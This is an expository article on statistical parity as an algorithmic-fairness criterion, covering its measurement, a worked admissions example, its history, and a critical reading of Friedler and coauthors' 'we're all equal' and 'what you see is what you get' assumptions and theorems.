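# Statistical parity and the assumption that all groups are equal

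## What statistical parity requires and how it is measured

Statistical parity is a fairness criterion that requires a decision-maker, such as a bank, a university or a piece of software, to select members of different social groups at the same rate. If a bank approves 60 percent of the men who apply for a loan, it must also approve 60 percent of the women who apply. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the field that studies how automated systems treat different groups, use the criterion to audit and design such systems. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) lists other names for it, including demographic parity, equal acceptance rate and group fairness.

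People disagree about when equal rates are fair, and much of the disagreement is about whether the groups are alike in the quality that the decision should track, such as the ability to repay a loan. In 2016 the computer scientists Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian called the assumption that the groups are alike "we're all equal", and argued that the demand for parity depends on it. The definition of parity, however, doesn't refer to that quality.

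### The definition

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or religion, that has been a basis for unjustified treatment in the past and that the law or ordinary morality now protects. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) uses A for the protected attribute, D for the decision and Y for the outcome the decision-maker would like to know in advance, such as whether a borrower will repay. D is 1 when the person receives the favourable decision and 0 otherwise.

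Two rates follow. The selection rate of a group is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision. The base rate is the share who have the outcome in question, so that if 70 of every 100 borrowers in a group repay, its base rate is 0.70. Statistical parity constrains only the selection rate. For two groups, coded 0 and 1, it requires

P(D = 1 | A = 0) = P(D = 1 | A = 1)

where P means probability and the vertical bar reads "given". The chance of selection, given membership of one group, must equal the chance given membership of the other.

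Statistical parity can also be stated in terms of representation. Suppose the groups have N₀ and N₁ applicants and the decision-maker selects the same share q of each. Group 1 then supplies qN₁ of the q(N₀ + N₁) people selected. This is a share of N₁/(N₀ + N₁), the same as the group's share of the applicants. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* proves that the implication holds in both directions, so equal selection rates are equivalent to proportional representation among those selected. Representation here is relative to the pool of applicants, so if few members of a group apply, parity does nothing to raise their number.

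Many systems produce a score instead of a yes or no, and someone else later chooses the cutoff. The requirement for scores is stronger, because the whole distribution of scores must be the same in each group. Suppose half of each group scores above 50, but 20 percent of one group and 5 percent of the other score above 80. A cutoff at 50 produces equal selection rates, but a cutoff at 80 selects one group at four times the rate of the other. Smola and Smola (2026) point out in *The Pokémon Theorem* that matching distributions are equivalent to equal selection rates at every cutoff. They also show that when a score can take infinitely many values, checking any finite list of cutoffs cannot establish that the distributions match.

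### Two groups of 1,000 applicants

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants for some opportunity. (In the formula above, group A would have the value 0 and group B the value 1.) According to the records, 600 applicants in group A and 400 in group B are qualified, so the recorded base rates are 0.60 and 0.40.

A decision-maker who selects exactly the people recorded as qualified takes 600 from A and 400 from B. These selections match the records but violate statistical parity.

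The decision-maker can restore parity by accepting 600 applicants from each group, including 200 from B who are recorded as unqualified. Accepting 400 from each also works, but it means rejecting 200 applicants from A who are recorded as qualified. To keep the total at 1,000, the decision-maker can accept 500 from each, which means accepting 100 applicants from B who are recorded as unqualified and rejecting 100 from A who are recorded as qualified. For any equal number between 400 and 600, even the best choice of individuals leaves 200 of the 2,000 decisions inconsistent with the records.

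Whether that is a drawback depends on whether the records are right, which we cannot tell from the arithmetic. The count of 400 for group B may be accurate. Or the records may miss qualified people in B or overstate the qualifications of some people in A, in which case the 200 decisions that look like errors are corrections.

### Difference, ratio and tolerance

The two usual measures of how far decisions fall short of parity are the parity gap, which is the difference between the groups' selection rates, and the ratio of the smaller rate to the larger. In the example, when the decision-maker follows the records, the gap is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points, and the ratio is 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. Perfect parity means a gap of 0 and a ratio of 1. When there are more than two groups, auditors often report the largest gap between any pair.

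*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) generalizes the gap to decisions with more than two possible results. The general gap is half the sum of the differences between the groups in how often each result occurs, ignoring signs. If this gap is at most ε (epsilon, a small number), the decisions satisfy parity "up to bias ε". For a yes-or-no decision, it equals the ordinary gap. In the example, the rates of yes and no each differ by 0.20, and half of their sum, 0.40, is 0.20.

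The difference between two groups' rates and the ratio of those rates can give opposite impressions of the same system. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) asked eight vision-language models, AI systems that take in images as well as text, questions about photographs of faces. They counted how often each model gave members of each group an adverse label, such as "sick" or "suspect". On the healthcare questions, InternVL3 gave adverse labels to 0.1 percent of Asian faces and 0.9 percent of Black faces, a gap of 0.8 percentage points, although the second rate is nine times the first. Llama-3.2-Vision gave adverse labels to 46.2 percent of women and 58.0 percent of men, a gap of 11.8 points and a ratio of 1.3.

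Ratios also depend on which outcome one counts. If we count the faces that did not receive an adverse label, InternVL3's rates become 99.9 and 99.1 percent, and dividing the smaller by the larger gives 0.99, almost perfect parity. Llama-3.2-Vision's rates become 53.8 and 42.0 percent, a ratio of 0.78. InternVL3, which had the worse ratio when we counted adverse labels, now has the better one. The gap in percentage points is the same either way, which is a reason to report both the gap and the ratio, as Khazaie and colleagues do, and to state which outcome the ratio compares.

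Few people insist on exact equality, partly because closing the last few points of the gap can reduce accuracy considerably. A tolerance sets how much inequality is acceptable. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) works through a case with a tolerance of 0.05 on the gap, in which selection rates of 60 and 56 percent pass but rates of 60 and 52 percent fail. Bian and You (2025) set out the equivalent for ratios in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, with a minimum of 0.8, taken from the four-fifths rule in American employment law.

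The idea of parity does not itself determine which measure or tolerance to use, but the choice changes what the decision-maker has to do. Someone who takes 600 people from group A must take at least 550 from B to keep the gap within 0.05, but only 480 to keep the ratio at 0.8. According to the records, the first rule admits 150 unqualified applicants and the second admits 80.

A gap can also arise by chance. If groups of ten applicants had 6 and 4 people selected, the gap would again be 0.20, but its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) would be about 0.22, so chance could easily explain it. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, the standard error falls to about 0.02, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) criticises the common practice of comparing a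 single number with a fixed threshold, because it raises false alarms about small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. The paper proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size. An auditor can use such a test to judge whether a gap is real, but still needs the tolerance to decide whether a real gap is too large.

### A criterion that never consults the outcome

Statistical parity compares decisions (D) across groups (A) "without conditioning on the true outcome" (Y) (*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, 2026). Two rival criteria, equalized odds and predictive parity, do take the outcome into account.

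An identity set out in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) makes plain how much the omission hides. Call the share of a group's qualified members who are selected its true positive rate, and the share of its unqualified members who are selected its false positive rate. Then

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Very different pairs of true and false positive rates can add up to the same selection rate. Group B, with its recorded base rate of 0.40, shows how different. Here are three ways to pick 600 of its 1,000 applicants, judged by the records:

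| How the 600 are picked | Qualified people selected | Unqualified people selected | True positive rate | False positive rate | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every qualified person first | 400 | 200 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| By lottery (on average) | 240 | 360 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Unqualified people only | 0 | 600 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

If the decision-maker takes the 600 qualified people from group A, all three methods give a parity gap of zero, including the last one, which rejects every qualified member of B.

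Dwork and colleagues treated this as a practical danger. A firm could deliberately pick unqualified members of a group so that their failure would seem to justify discrimination later. They also reported a milder variant, in which some firms that face audits of their interview lists make sure to invite enough minority candidates but take less trouble to invite the strongest. The problem can also arise without any intent to harm. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes a company that has mostly hired from one group and so is better at judging that group's applicants. If it hires from both groups at the same rate, it makes more mistakes in the unfamiliar group, which then gets a poor track record.

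A model can also satisfy statistical parity while making bad decisions for every group. In the *FairLens* tests, Llama-3.2-Vision assigned a role or status on 99.0 percent of the questions where the correct response was that the photograph did not provide enough information. Its rates for different groups were within 0.7 points of one another.

The main attraction of statistical parity is that it ignores outcomes. An auditor can compute the parity gap from a list of decisions and group memberships, without knowing who would have repaid a loan or done a job well. That information is often missing, because an employer, for example, never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) lists the existence of a trustworthy outcome, or "ground truth", among the facts that should guide the choice of a criterion. Where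 outcomes do exist, they may come from supervisors' ratings or arrest records that are themselves prejudiced, and the parity gap avoids that prejudice because it doesn't use them. However, ignoring outcomes also means that parity cannot detect careless selection. How much weight to give this drawback against the protection from biased records depends on how far one trusts the records.

### Three ways to impose parity

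Deleting the protected attribute from the data does not produce parity, because other features usually reveal the group. For example, a browsing history can predict a person's sex well, even though a single website visit reveals little about it. Methods that do work intervene at different stages.

The earliest point at which an engineer can enforce parity is in the data, by transforming the applicants' features until group membership cannot be inferred from them, even in combination. Any deterministic training process that then uses only the transformed features will satisfy parity, because it cannot recover the removed information. The organisation that transforms the data therefore does not need to know how others will use it.

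A second method enforces parity during training. A learning algorithm normally searches for the rule that makes the fewest or least serious errors, and the engineer also requires selection rates to match, exactly or within a tolerance. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan write in *Classification* that this can preserve the most accuracy, because the algorithm looks for the best rule among those that satisfy parity. The method requires access to the raw data and the training process, which outside auditors and buyers of finished systems rarely have.

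The third leaves the finished system alone and sets a separate cutoff for each group. In the running example, if applicants are ranked by score, the decision-maker lowers group B's cutoff until 600 people clear it. This works on any scoring system, including one whose inner workings are secret. The usual objection is that it openly treats two people with identical scores differently because of their group.

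### From test fairness to data mining

These ideas came out of a dispute, after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, about whether the tests that American schools and employers used were discriminatory. Psychologists tried to answer the question with statistics, and *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces their work. In 1966 Anne Cleary defined a test as biased if it consistently over- or underpredicted the later performance of some group. Robert Thorndike argued in 1971 that fairness depended on how people used a test, and he allowed different cutoffs for different groups. The same year Richard Darlington compared four criteria. The last, which he called "starkly simple" and discussed only briefly, was that test scores should have no correlation with group membership, which is a slightly weaker form of statistical parity.

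Research of this kind largely stopped after 1976, with no agreement on which definition to use. But in 1981 the United States Employment Service began ranking each test-taker only against members of the same ethnic group, so that a common percentile cutoff would select every group at the same rate. Congress banned this "race-norming" in 1991.

Computer scientists arrived at the criterion again around 2009 and 2010, through work on data mining. Researchers such as Kamiran and Calders worried that a program trained on discriminatory decisions would learn to repeat them, and looked for ways to train a fair classifier on unfair data. Several of the early methods were designed to equalize selection rates. By 2011 Dwork and colleagues were arguing that parity was inadequate as a general definition of fairness, and proposed starting instead from the principle that similar individuals should be treated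 similarly.

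## The framework of Friedler and coauthors and its two assumptions

To treat similar people similarly, a decision-maker has to know who is similar, and records may be a poor guide. For example, two equally able applicants can have different test scores. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) built a mathematical framework around this gap between people and their records. They thought that nearly all proposals for fair algorithms depended on unstated beliefs about the world, which often contradicted one another, so they wanted to separate these beliefs from the methods that follow from them.

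### Three spaces

Their main example is college admissions. Suppose a college is looking for potential, and counts grit (roughly, perseverance towards a chosen goal) as part of potential. Nobody can observe grit directly, so the college asks applicants to fill in a questionnaire about themselves and turns the answers into a score, which it uses to help decide whom to admit.

The framework assigns each stage its own space. The construct space contains the applicants as they really are, described by the qualities the college would like to base its decision on, such as grit. The observed space contains what the college has on file, such as the survey score, school grades and scores on the SAT, a standardized test for American college applicants. The decision space contains the results, which may be a yes or no for each applicant or a prediction of how well each will do.

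The paper gives other examples of the same division. A parole board that wants to know a prisoner's propensity to commit crime may have only a family history of crime to go on, and an employer who wants to know how well applicants know the job may count their years of experience. These examples suggest that the record can be only loosely connected to the quality of interest. A record may be a noisy version of one quality, a mixture of several, or unrelated to any of them, and some qualities may leave no record at all.

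Someone has to choose the construct and the point in time it refers to. Under the framework, a college that cares about intelligence could choose intelligence at birth or at eighteen.

Somebody also has to choose which decision to examine. Friedler and colleagues use this point to answer Dwork and colleagues' objection about employers who balance their interview lists with weak minority candidates. If the decision space includes the hires, the disparity is plain when such an employer hires only white applicants. This reply doesn't help an auditor who can see only the interview list.

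### Distances within and between the spaces

Each space has a measure of distance between its members. Friedler and coauthors assume that distance in the construct space correctly reflects how alike two people are for the task. If a college cares only about grit, for example, two applicants with equal grit are close together in that space, however much they differ otherwise. We can then ask how much moving from one space to the next changes these distances.

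The simplest measure of this is distortion. If f takes each person in a space X to a point in a space Y, its distortion ρ_f (ρ is the Greek letter rho) is the smallest number for which

|d_X(p, q) − d_Y(f(p), f(q))| ≤ ρ_f

holds for every pair of people p and q, where d_X and d_Y are the distances in the two spaces. If two applicants differ by 1 point in grit but by 3 points in their survey scores, the distortion is at least 2. The worst pair sets the value, so one badly measured applicant is enough to make it large.

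The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two whole groups are. If we picture each group's scores as a heap of earth spread along a scale, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the share of earth moved times how far it moves. In the example of two groups of 1,000 applicants, we put people recorded as unqualified at 0 and the others at 1. Group A has 600 people at 1 and group B has 400, so we have to move a fifth of group B's heap by a distance of 1, and the Wasserstein distance is 0.20. The same calculation on yes-or-no decisions gives the parity gap, so statistical parity means that the groups are at distance zero in the decision space.

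Grit and survey scores may be on different scales, so Friedler and coauthors also need a way to compare arrangements of people in different spaces. They use the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which matches the members of two spaces as well as possible and measures how much the distances between pairs still differ.

With these tools they define group skew:

σ = ρ_b / ρ_w

The numerator, ρ_b, is the between-group distortion. It measures how much the distances between groups change from one space to the other, with each group treated as a single point. The denominator, ρ_w, is the within-group distortion, the average change in the arrangement of people inside each group. Dividing by ρ_w is meant to keep a change that affects everybody alike, such as a switch to a wider scale, from counting as unequal treatment.

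Suppose that in each of two equally large groups, half the applicants have a grit of 4 and half have a grit of 6. The survey gives these two halves scores of 5 and 8 in group A, but 2 and 5 in group B. The distance between the groups has grown from 0 to 3, and the distance between the two halves of each group has grown from 2 to 3. The formulas multiply both changes by a quarter, which cancels when the first is divided by the second, so the group skew is 3/1 = 3.

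The ratio is undefined when nothing changes within the groups, because the denominator is then zero. Friedler and colleagues call this case unlikely and avoid it by shifting every data point at random by a small amount, δ (delta). But a uniform deduction, one of the simplest forms of measurement bias, produces this case. If a survey scored every member of group B 3 points too low and measured everyone else correctly, the skew would depend heavily on how much random noise the analyst had added.

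### What "fair" and "non-discriminatory" mean here

Friedler and colleagues define fairness as a property of the whole route from construct to decision. A route f is (ε, ε′)-fair if, for any two people x and y,

d_P(x, y) ≤ ε implies d_O(f(x), f(y)) ≤ ε′

where d_P is the distance in the construct space and d_O is the distance in the decision space. In words, people who are close in the qualities that matter get close decisions. This is individual fairness as Dwork and colleagues proposed it, with the clarification that similarity refers to the construct and not to the record.

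The definition doesn't restrict how people who are far apart are treated, so a college that admitted everyone would satisfy it. Friedler and coauthors exclude such trivial solutions separately, by requiring that every possible decision go to somebody. The University of Washington lecture notes *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (2020) point out that fairness in this sense is weaker than low distortion, which would preserve large distances as well as small ones.

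Friedler and coauthors call a process t-nondiscriminatory if the group skew between the construct space and the decision space is at most t. Skew can enter between the construct and the record as measurement bias, which they call structural bias, or between the record and the decision, which they call direct discrimination. As an example of structural bias, they cite research which found that verbal questions on the SAT work differently for African-American test-takers, so the scores may not be a valid measure of that group's ability.

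Both "fair" and "non-discriminatory" have narrower meanings here than in ordinary speech, and neither term determines whether a decision is just or lawful. A college can be fair in the technical sense while admitting very few members of a group, provided that those it rejects have less of the construct, whatever the reason. It can be non-discriminatory while admitting two groups at different rates, if the groups differ by about as much in the construct. If the groups do differ, admitting them at equal rates can count as discriminatory, because the decisions remove a distance that existed between the groups.

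### The two assumptions

Both definitions refer to the construct space, which cannot be observed, so nobody can check directly whether a college satisfies either one. The college has to make an assumption about that space, and the paper offers two axioms.

"What you see is what you get" (WYSIWYG) is the assumption that the distortion between the construct space and the observed space is at most some very small ε, such as 0.01. For the college, this means that some combination of grades and SAT scores correctly compares applicants' true ability.

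Taken literally, the axiom is strict. If applicants are either qualified or unqualified, and the distance between the two is 1, then a single wrong entry among 2,000 produces a distortion of 1. Friedler and colleagues nonetheless think someone who accepts WYSIWYG can handle random errors with standard statistical techniques. They worry about errors that affect some groups more than others.

"We're all equal" (WAE) is the assumption that in the construct space

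W(X_i, X_j) < ε

for every pair of groups X_i and X_j, where W is the Wasserstein distance and ε is again small. Individuals may still differ as much as one likes. Each group can contain people with a great deal of grit and people with hardly any, so long as the proportions are nearly the same from group to group. A college that accepts WAE will treat a gap between groups in SAT scores as a fault in the scores.

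WYSIWYG concerns the step from construct to record, and WAE concerns the construct alone. Both are true if the groups are alike and the records reflect this, and both are false if the groups differ and the records exaggerate the difference. They cannot both be true when the gap between the groups' records is large. If measurement changes no distance by more than ε₁, groups that start within ε₂ of each other must have records within ε₁ + ε₂ of each other. In the example of 1,000 applicants per group, the records are 0.20 apart, and tolerances of 0.01 each would allow only 0.02.

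Later authors often simplify by dropping the tolerances. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018), by Yeom and Tschantz, defines WAE as the assumption that the groups are identical in the construct space and WYSIWYG as the assumption that the records are accurate. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) adopts these definitions. The two assumptions, defined this way, contradict each other whenever the records show any difference between the groups.

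Rejecting WYSIWYG does not require accepting WAE. Friedler and colleagues acknowledge that measurement bias may exist alongside real differences between groups, but they expect people who suspect such bias to assume WAE in practice, because those people know little else about the construct.

WAE can also be either a belief or a policy. As a belief, it is the factual claim that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the construct, such as grit or intelligence. As a policy, it means that the decision-maker treats the groups as equal even if they differ in performance, because the difference comes from circumstances outside people's control, such as the quality of the neighbourhood school. Friedler and coauthors draw on John Roemer's work on equality of opportunity for the second reading. They use a single axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same.

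The reasons for the two readings are quite different, though. Strong enough evidence of a real difference between the groups would refute the belief but not the policy, which already allows for a difference and rests on a moral claim about which disadvantages a college should disregard.

### Three admissions policies

Friedler and colleagues illustrate the choice of axiom with three policies that a college might adopt.

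A college might want only students who have reached a high level of achievement. The construct is then potential, intelligence and diligence at the time of the decision. If the admissions office thinks its records represent these qualities accurately, it accepts WYSIWYG. If it thinks systematic gaps between groups are inaccuracies, perhaps because exam questions favour people from one culture, it accepts WAE. Two colleges with the same goal can therefore need different methods because they disagree about whether an exam measures all groups accurately.

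A college might instead look for innate potential, in which case the construct is the same list of qualities as they were at birth. Friedler and coauthors say that either axiom can be assumed here too, but WYSIWYG becomes much harder to believe, because school grades and a test taken in the last years of school would have to show what someone was like as a newborn. WAE becomes easier to believe, because a person can think that groups are equal at birth and that unequal schooling has made them unequal by eighteen. Later writers turned this difference into separate assumptions of equal potential and equal ability.

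Finally, a college might see itself as a social equalizer and aim to admit applicants from different class backgrounds at about the same rate. To fit this policy into the framework, Friedler and coauthors describe the construct as the qualities that applicants would have if their class backgrounds were equal, and they place the policy under WAE. It's hard to see what evidence could count against WAE here, because nobody can observe how the applicants would have turned out in other circumstances, and the college has chosen the construct to suit its aim.

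Roemer asks when in a person's life these policies should level the playing field, and from what point people should be held responsible for their own effort and choices. According to Friedler and coauthors, a college that thinks the playing field should be levelled at admission should assume WAE, while one that means to judge only applicants' own efforts may be right to assume WYSIWYG.

### The two groups of 1,000 under each assumption

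If the decision-maker accepts 600 people from each group, 200 of those from B are unqualified according to the records.

Under WYSIWYG, the records are accurate, so the decision-maker has given places to 200 people who do not meet the standard.

Under WAE, group B has as many qualified applicants as group A. If the records for A are right, each group has 600, and 200 qualified people in B are wrongly recorded as unqualified. The extra places correspond to these 200 people.

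The distances between the groups make the contrast exact:

| Assumption | Distance in true qualification | Distance in decisions that follow the records | Distance in decisions under parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WYSIWYG | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| WAE | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

If WYSIWYG is true, decisions based on the records preserve the real differences between groups, while parity removes those differences from the decisions. If WAE is true, the groups do not really differ, so parity matches reality and decisions based on the records introduce a difference that isn't there. The paper's theorems generalize this pattern.

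WAE implies that both groups have the same number of qualified applicants, but it does not determine that number. It could also be 400, if the records overstate group A by 200, or 500, if they overstate A and understate B by 100 each. WAE also does not identify the 200 qualified people in B whom the records missed. If the decision-maker cannot tell which of the 600 people in B recorded as unqualified are in fact qualified, and picks 200 of them at random, only about 67 will be qualified. Group B would get the right number of places, but about 133 of them would go to unqualified people.

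### What changed in 2021

The three authors later published a revised and less mathematical version, *The (Im)possibility of fairness* (2021), in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. Its main addition is a fourth space. The 2016 paper distinguished true from recorded features but had only one space for decisions, which the 2021 article splits in the same way. The ideal decision depends on how well a student will do in college, and the recorded stand-in might be the student's average grade after the first year. The split is useful because a program learns from past outcomes as well as applicants' features, and either may be badly measured.

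In a framework with four spaces, people can assume WAE about outcomes and WYSIWYG about features, and the authors say many do. An engineer who equalizes selection rates but trains the program on unaltered data treats the groups as equal in the outcome and takes the applicants' features at face value. An engineer who first transforms the features to remove differences between groups applies WAE to the features as well.

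The article also covers equalized odds, which the 2016 paper did not discuss. The authors put it under WYSIWYG, even though it compares groups, because an auditor who compares error rates has to check decisions against recorded outcomes. They also restate non-discrimination in words, as the requirement that groups with similar true features receive similar decisions on the whole. This wording covers only groups that are alike, whereas the 2016 formula also applied to groups that differ. However, the article still describes the aim as a lack of group skew.

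Friedler and coauthors had also become less neutral by 2021. In 2016 they left the choice of axiom to the system designer's beliefs. In 2021 they thought that social scientists had documented measurement bias in criminal justice and education so extensively that WYSIWYG was not a reasonable assumption there, and they urged data scientists to consult experts in the field and the people affected by the decisions. However, evidence against WYSIWYG doesn't establish WAE, because records can be biased even when there are real differences between groups.

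### How toolkits and surveys took up the assumptions

The two assumptions are now standard teaching material. A University of Washington lecture in spring 2026 still introduced both through college admissions. People have used them mostly as a rule for choosing a fairness metric.

Mahoney, Varshney and Hind (2020), in *AI Fairness*, presented the two assumptions, "we're all equal" (WAE) and "what you see is what you get" (WYSIWYG), to users of AI Fairness 360, IBM's open-source toolkit for measuring and reducing bias. The toolkit then contained 77 metrics, so users needed a way to choose among them. *AI Fairness 360*, a summary of the toolkit's guidance, recommends the difference or ratio of the groups' selection rates to those who accept WAE. It recommends the average odds difference, which is the average of the gaps between groups in true and false positive rates, to those who accept WYSIWYG.

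IBM's *Advertising Playbook for AI Fairness 360* explains that if the records are already biased, it makes little sense to judge a model by its accuracy on them, and it is better to compare selection rates. The playbook applies the same rule to methods of correcting bias. "Massaging", for example, changes the recorded labels of borderline cases, from unfavourable to favourable in the disadvantaged group and the other way round in the advantaged one. IBM recommends it only to those who accept WAE, which makes sense, since someone who trusted the labels would have no reason to change them.

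The 2016 paper paired WYSIWYG with individual fairness. Mahoney and colleagues instead describe both assumptions as positions within group fairness, so their toolkit pairs WYSIWYG with equalized odds. The 2021 article supports this use of WYSIWYG, but a reader who knew only the toolkit could miss that Friedler and colleagues originally contrasted parity with individual fairness.

There is less agreement about individual error rates. *AI Fairness 360* lists the ratios of false positive and false negative rates as tied to neither assumption. Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues (2024), in *Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness*, likewise treated four ratios of error rates as hybrids when they compared ways of training models on health data, and used the ratio of selection rates to represent WAE. Keydana (2021), in *Starting to think about AI Fairness*, instead puts equal error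 rates and predictive parity under WYSIWYG. Keydana's classification fits the framework better, because any calculation of a false negative rate relies on some record of who was qualified.

Surveys have used the assumptions to sort the technical literature, and the definitions have shifted in the process. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Fairness in Ranking*, classify methods for ranking people partly by the assumption behind them. They describe WAE as the view that any differences between groups come from a biased process of observation, and give biased school systems and biased IQ tests as examples. But a biased test misreports what students can do, whereas a biased school system can reduce what they can do, and an accurate test would then show a real difference. Someone who wants to disregard that difference has to adopt WAE as a policy, because it would be false as a belief about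 the groups' abilities.

IBM's playbook also changes the meaning of WYSIWYG, describing it as the view that there are "inherent differences" between the groups. The axiom concerns only the accuracy of the records, and a person can accept it while attributing every recorded gap to poverty or poor schools. *Getting Started*, in the documentation for the AI Fairness 360 toolkit, uses "we're all equal" for an index of inequality that is calculated without regard to how similar individuals are. In the 2016 paper, the phrase referred only to groups, whose members could be unequal to any degree.

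## What Friedler and coauthors proved, and how far the proofs reach

The practice of matching a fairness metric to an assumption about the data goes back to three short theorems and an argument by example in the 2016 paper. They concern mechanisms, which are rules that turn records into decisions. Friedler and colleagues define an individual fairness mechanism as one that keeps the distance between any two people's decisions within a set tolerance of the distance between their records. A group fairness mechanism keeps every pair of groups within a set Wasserstein distance of each other in the decision space. When that distance is zero, this is statistical parity. Both kinds of mechanism must also use every available decision.

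### Preserving distances when the records are accurate

Under WYSIWYG, an individual fairness mechanism guarantees fairness as the paper defines it, meaning that people who are close in the construct space get close decisions (Theorem 4.1).

The proof adds up errors. Suppose the records misstate distances by at most a, and the mechanism changes them by at most b. Two people within ε of each other in the construct space have records within ε + a of each other, so their decisions are within ε + a + b. The whole process is therefore (ε, ε′)-fair with

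ε′ = ε + a + b

If two applicants differ by 0.05 in ability, a is 0.01 and b is 0.02, their decisions differ by at most 0.08.

This argument is sound, but it needs only part of the mechanism's definition, the requirement that the mechanism never stretch a distance by much. The definition also forbids shrinking distances, so people who are far apart must get decisions that are about equally far apart. This extra requirement becomes a problem when there are only two possible decisions.

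### Yes-or-no decisions

Theorem 4.2 concerns discrete decisions, such as yes or no, where any two different decisions are at distance 1. It states that even under WYSIWYG, no mechanism that uses all the decisions can be fair, because for any distance, however small, some pair of people that close together will get different decisions.

Friedler and colleagues prove this by drawing a ball around one person's record, which contains everyone within a certain distance. They let the ball grow until it includes somebody with a different decision. They argue that near its edge there must be two people who are very close together and get different decisions. If applicants are spread along a test scale with a pass mark of 70, these might be an applicant who scored 69 and one who scored 70.

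The argument fails if the population has a gap at the cutoff. The paper rules this out by calling the mechanism injective, meaning that it never gives two people the same decision. But a yes-or-no rule applied to thousands of people gives many of them the same decision.

Theorem 4.2 is false as stated, and two well-separated clusters give a counterexample. Suppose half the applicants score between 0 and 0.1, the other half score between 0.9 and 1, and the scores are accurate. A college accepts everyone above 0.5. Any two applicants within 0.5 of each other are in the same cluster and get the same decision, so the rule is fair, and it uses both decisions. The two groups of 1,000 applicants give a simpler counterexample. If every applicant is either qualified or unqualified, and the records are right, accepting exactly the qualified people treats like people alike.

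It becomes true if we add the condition that a chain of people, with only a small distance between neighbours, leads from somebody who is accepted to somebody who is rejected. The decision must then change between two neighbours, who are close together. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, prove a result of this kind for convex populations, in which every point on the straight line between two possible people is also a possible person. They show that picking a rule at random from a list of n rules helps, but leaves an unfairness of at least 1/n. Real applicants never form a perfect continuum, but a large pool with finely graded scores usually has people just above and just below the cutoff, so the corrected theorem still covers many ordinary decisions.

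It also limits how useful Theorem 4.1 is to them. The distance between two yes-or-no decisions is either 0 or 1, so a mechanism that changes no distance by more than 0.2 can exist only if the distance between every pair of records is within 0.2 of 0 or 1, as in the two clusters. If applicants are spread evenly along the scale, some pairs are 0.5 apart, and any yes-or-no rule changes that distance by 0.5. Theorem 4.1 is still true then, but no mechanism with a small tolerance meets its condition.

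Friedler and colleagues introduce the theorem by saying that under WYSIWYG "we can always be fair". That is right for graded decisions, such as predicting each applicant's college grades. But if a college then admits everyone above a certain prediction, the guarantee does not cover those admissions decisions.

### Deciding by lottery

Dwork and colleagues had avoided this problem in 2011 by letting a rule assign each person a probability of acceptance. Their fairness condition, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition, is

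|P(yes for x) − P(yes for y)| ≤ d(x, y)

for every two people x and y, where d is the distance between them. Applicants who are 0.01 apart can differ by at most one percentage point in their chances. Because a probability can take any value from 0 to 1, the chance of admission can rise gradually along the scale with no jump at a cutoff. Friedler and coauthors' framework compares the decisions themselves, so in that framework the jump remains.

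The drawback is that luck decides some cases. Two people with the same chance can get different results, and Wu and colleagues point out that one person who applies twice can too. If the college makes a separate draw for each applicant, two people who each have a 50 percent chance get opposite results half the time. If it instead draws a single random cutoff and accepts everyone whose chance is at least that high, two people with similar chances nearly always get the same result, but the college can't predict how many people it will admit. If everybody had a 50 percent chance, it would admit everyone or no one. Wu and colleagues propose a compromise that usually gives similar people the same random cutoff and draws separate cutoffs for dissimilar people.

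### Equal treatment when the groups are equal

Theorem 4.3 gives the case for parity. Under WAE, the groups are within ε of each other in the construct space. A group fairness mechanism puts them within ε′ of each other in the decisions. Friedler and colleagues conclude that the group skew between construct and decisions satisfies

σ ≤ max(ε, ε′)/δ

where δ is the size of the random shift that they apply to every data point.

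Group skew is the change in distances between groups divided by the change within groups. If two groups start at most ε apart and end at most ε′ apart, the distance between them can't have changed by more than the larger of ε and ε′, which limits the numerator. The proof assumes that the random shifts keep the denominator at δ or above, so group skew is at most max(ε, ε′)/δ.

The proof does not depend on how the records relate to the construct, so the theorem applies however biased the records are. This makes it useful to someone who distrusts them. When both tolerances are zero, the groups were alike and their decisions are alike, so the process has not moved them apart. This conclusion follows almost directly from the definitions and relies mainly on WAE.

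The numerical bound is much less useful, because the analyst chooses δ. Suppose the groups are 0.01 apart in the construct and 0.02 apart in the decisions. For the same college and applicants, the bound is 0.2 with δ = 0.1 and 20 with δ = 0.001. A skew above 1 means that distances between groups changed more than distances within them, so a bound of 20 guarantees very little.

Choosing a large δ doesn't solve this. Friedler and colleagues say that the random shifts add an amount of order δ to both the numerator and the denominator, but their proof counts only the amount added to the denominator. If the shifts can add cδ to the numerator, for some constant c, the bound becomes max(ε, ε′)/δ + c, which never falls below c no matter how much noise the analyst adds.

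The proof also relies on an assumption about the denominator that can fail. In large groups, similar random shifts in the two spaces blur both arrangements of people in much the same way, so the difference between them can stay close to zero. Theorem 4.3 therefore supports a qualitative link between WAE and parity, but an auditor should not treat its bound as a limit on actual discrimination.

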